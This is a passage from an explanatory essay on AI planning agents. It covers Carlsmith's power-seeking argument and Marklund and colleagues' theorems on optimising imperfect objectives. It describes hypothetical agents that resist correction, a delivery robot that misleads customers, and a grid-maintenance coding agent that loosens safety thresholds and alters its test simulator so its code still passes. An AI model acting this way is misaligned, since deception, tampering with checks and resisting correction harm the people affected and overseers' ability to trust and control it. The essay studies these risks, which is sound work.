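Such a rule would usually not come up in five games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used. However, their language model had the full written rules, and they measured accuracy on separate games that included play by tree search. The danger is greatest when the written description omits the rule. When Aguilar Martín tested language models under that condition, more examples did not help. The models translated the rules they were given into code but never inferred the missing one from records of play.

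A faulty belief model can do even more damage. Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon in which the belief model is wrong only in situations that skilled players reach. The model made no mistakes in 8,156 checks on random games, but the planner that used it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

He built these examples to show that the problem can occur, so they don't show how common it is. On small games with complete rules, he found no gap between passing the test and playing well. His remedy also requires correct rules to check against. Nobody has a complete set of rules for an office or an electricity grid, so an agent planning there may discover a missing rule only when a plan fails.

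### When planning leads to seeking power

A broad model gives a planner new ways to fail, but it also contains facts that would help with almost any goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) identifies two properties that an AI needs before such facts can lead it to seek power. The first is agentic planning, which means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The second is strategic awareness, which means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

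As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith suggests asking whether a system could use its models to answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It must be able to answer about as well as a person and use the same models when it plans. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero all count as agentic planners, but AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too.

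A language model might pass the question-answering part easily and still not qualify. Carlsmith's example is a system that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one. It is not planning in his sense unless it writes the plan to achieve an objective of its own. But a system can count as planning without an explicit search, if it does something close enough to planning for people to predict its behaviour on that basis.

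His argument about risk adds a third condition, that the system outperforms the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. He expects strong incentives to build systems that meet all three conditions, because planning and strategic awareness are useful for many jobs. But he also says people might rely on other systems, because tasks such as translating a document or classifying a protein don't seem to require strategic awareness, and a specialised system may be cheaper and safer.

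If such a system has the wrong objective, it may resist correction, because keeping its power helps it achieve almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. In 2021, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Mathematical support for the link between having goals and seeking power is disputed. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to theorems about this link, including the one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Carlsmith argues informally, so a flaw in the theorems would not by itself refute him, but his case would then rest more on judgement.

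### Why it is hard to forbid a useful fact

Developers might accept a broad model and train the agent not to use certain parts of it. Some AI safety researchers argue that this becomes harder as an agent gets better at solving unfamiliar problems, because a general planner can use any helpful fact in its model, including facts about people.

Suppose the delivery robot's owners train it never to consider lying to customers. The robot notices that some customers take a long time to come to the door. It compares the wording of past messages with the waiting times, turns the problem into a search for the wording with the shortest predicted wait, and chooses a message that makes customers think the parcel is about to go back to the depot. None of these steps involves the idea of lying. Looking for patterns, simplifying a problem and searching for the best option are all methods the robot needs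 for honest work.

The training targeted the kinds of thought that had led the robot to lie, but the advantage of misleading customers comes from how customers behave. As long as that advantage exists, the robot may find it through a new combination of ordinary methods. Training the robot to avoid every such combination would make it much worse at its job.

If the argument is right, the owners have two ways to prevent deception. They can make it a losing strategy, for example by checking messages so reliably that sending a misleading one always leaves the robot worse off. Or they can make sure that the robot never combines its methods in this way, which would take a detailed understanding of how it thinks. The example is imaginary, and the argument does not show how often real systems would behave like this. It also assumes that the agent selects its messages by their results. Scoring each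 message for honesty as well gives some protection, but only if the agent's measure of honesty still works after the agent has restated the problem.

### Optimising an imperfect objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses what happens when a very capable planner pursues an objective that is only roughly right. In one example, a company has a coding agent maintain the software for an electricity grid, and scores the agent on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes improve the agent's score but make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

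In this mathematical model, the agent knows how likely each outcome is under each policy, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected score. An outcome can be a whole course of events, and its score comes from an objective that the designers wrote or trained. The agent never sees the designers' true preferences.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any result below a threshold V† that lies between two baselines. In the first, the agent acts without any information, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies on the floor. In the second, a superintelligent agent pursues an objective unrelated to what people want. They assume that the second is much worse, because such an agent could rearrange the world to suit that objective.

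Their main theorem says how much information the objective must contain about the designers' preferences to keep the expected result above that threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ v)

The number v is close to the average result of pursuing an unrelated objective, with an allowance for how much that result varies. D measures how different two probabilities are:

D(x ‖ v) = x log(x/v) + (1 − x) log[(1 − x)/(1 − v)]

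The number p is the attainability of the easiest outcome, meaning the average chance that a capable agent could produce that outcome if it tried. If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what the designers want.

The factor 1/p appears because the designers fix the objective before anyone knows which outcomes are possible. Suppose they could list safe outcomes in order of preference, and the agent could bring about only one in a million of them. The agent would go through about a million entries before finding one it could achieve, so the objective must be right about all of them.

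Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list would need millions or billions of outcomes. But finding a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to pick one out, however long its full description is. If v is one in a million and p is one in a billion, the theorem requires only about a gigabyte. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether the requirement is prohibitive.

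The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to a similar one an hour later. A second theorem therefore assumes instead that outcomes fall into groups, with equal values within a group and independent values across groups. The information required then depends on how easily the agent can reach each group.

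Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes may not help much, because if similar outcomes are possible or impossible together, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. This isn't true of every group. For example, "the parcel arrives on time and nobody is hurt" covers an enormous number of slightly different futures, and the delivery robot can nearly always reach one of them. If people's preferences divide the world into a few broad groups like this, p is close to 1 and the requirement is small.

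Both theorems also assume that how good an outcome is has no connection with whether the agent can reach it, and that the agent finds the best policy for its objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives a simple example in which optimising an objective that slightly confuses means with ends leads to very bad results. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces has a mild form of this problem.

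### How limiting capability helps

The third theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns agents that optimise less. Instead of taking the policy with the highest score, the agent starts from a harmless baseline and shifts towards policies that score well:

probability of a policy ∝ its baseline probability × exp(λ × its expected score)

The number λ sets how strongly the agent optimises. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to choose either of two policies, with expected scores of 0.6 and 0.5. The agent then chooses the first policy 52% of the time when λ is 1 and 99% of the time when λ is 50.

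Marklund and colleagues prove that with any information about people's preferences, however little, there is some objective and some value of λ with which the agent does better on average than the baseline, as long as some baseline policies turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because too little optimisation achieves nothing and too much leads to catastrophe. The theorem doesn't specify which objective or λ to choose, and the guaranteed improvement may be very small.

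Ataraxos shows a similar pattern on a small scale. Its search helped only when it was penalised for departing from the trained policy. The errors were in its predictions rather than its objective, but in both cases strong optimisation amplified them.

Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early and, often, by penalising a language model for moving too far from its behaviour before reinforcement learning. Both methods also limit how useful the system can become. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead keep learning what people want while it works, by asking questions and receiving feedback. Their theorems do not cover this case, because they assume that the designers fix the objective at the start.

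### Whether current models pursue one goal

These theorems describe an agent that maximises a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with fixed weights, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything when it acts. The system might still behave as if it were maximising an objective.

The opposing view is that today's language models mostly inherit human-like conduct from the text they learned to predict. Byrnes, who expects future AI to be ruthless, also attributes most of the abilities of today's models to imitation. Such a model may act as a patient tutor in one conversation and write a villain's lines in the next, with no single goal behind both. It has learned many facts about power but has no lasting objective that would lead it to use them.

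Cheating at chess is compatible with this view, since people cheat at games too. A better test would change the circumstances. If an agent stops tampering when someone slightly rewords the instructions, it was probably responding to how the text presented the situation. An agent that keeps finding other ways to tamper after someone blocks one is more likely to be aiming at a win.

An agent can also do harm without a lasting goal. Carlsmith does not require a planner's objectives to be long-term or the same in all circumstances, and he includes systems that plan only when given a task. The agent that maintains the electricity grid could loosen the safety thresholds and alter the simulator during one assignment, even if it pursued a different goal in the next.
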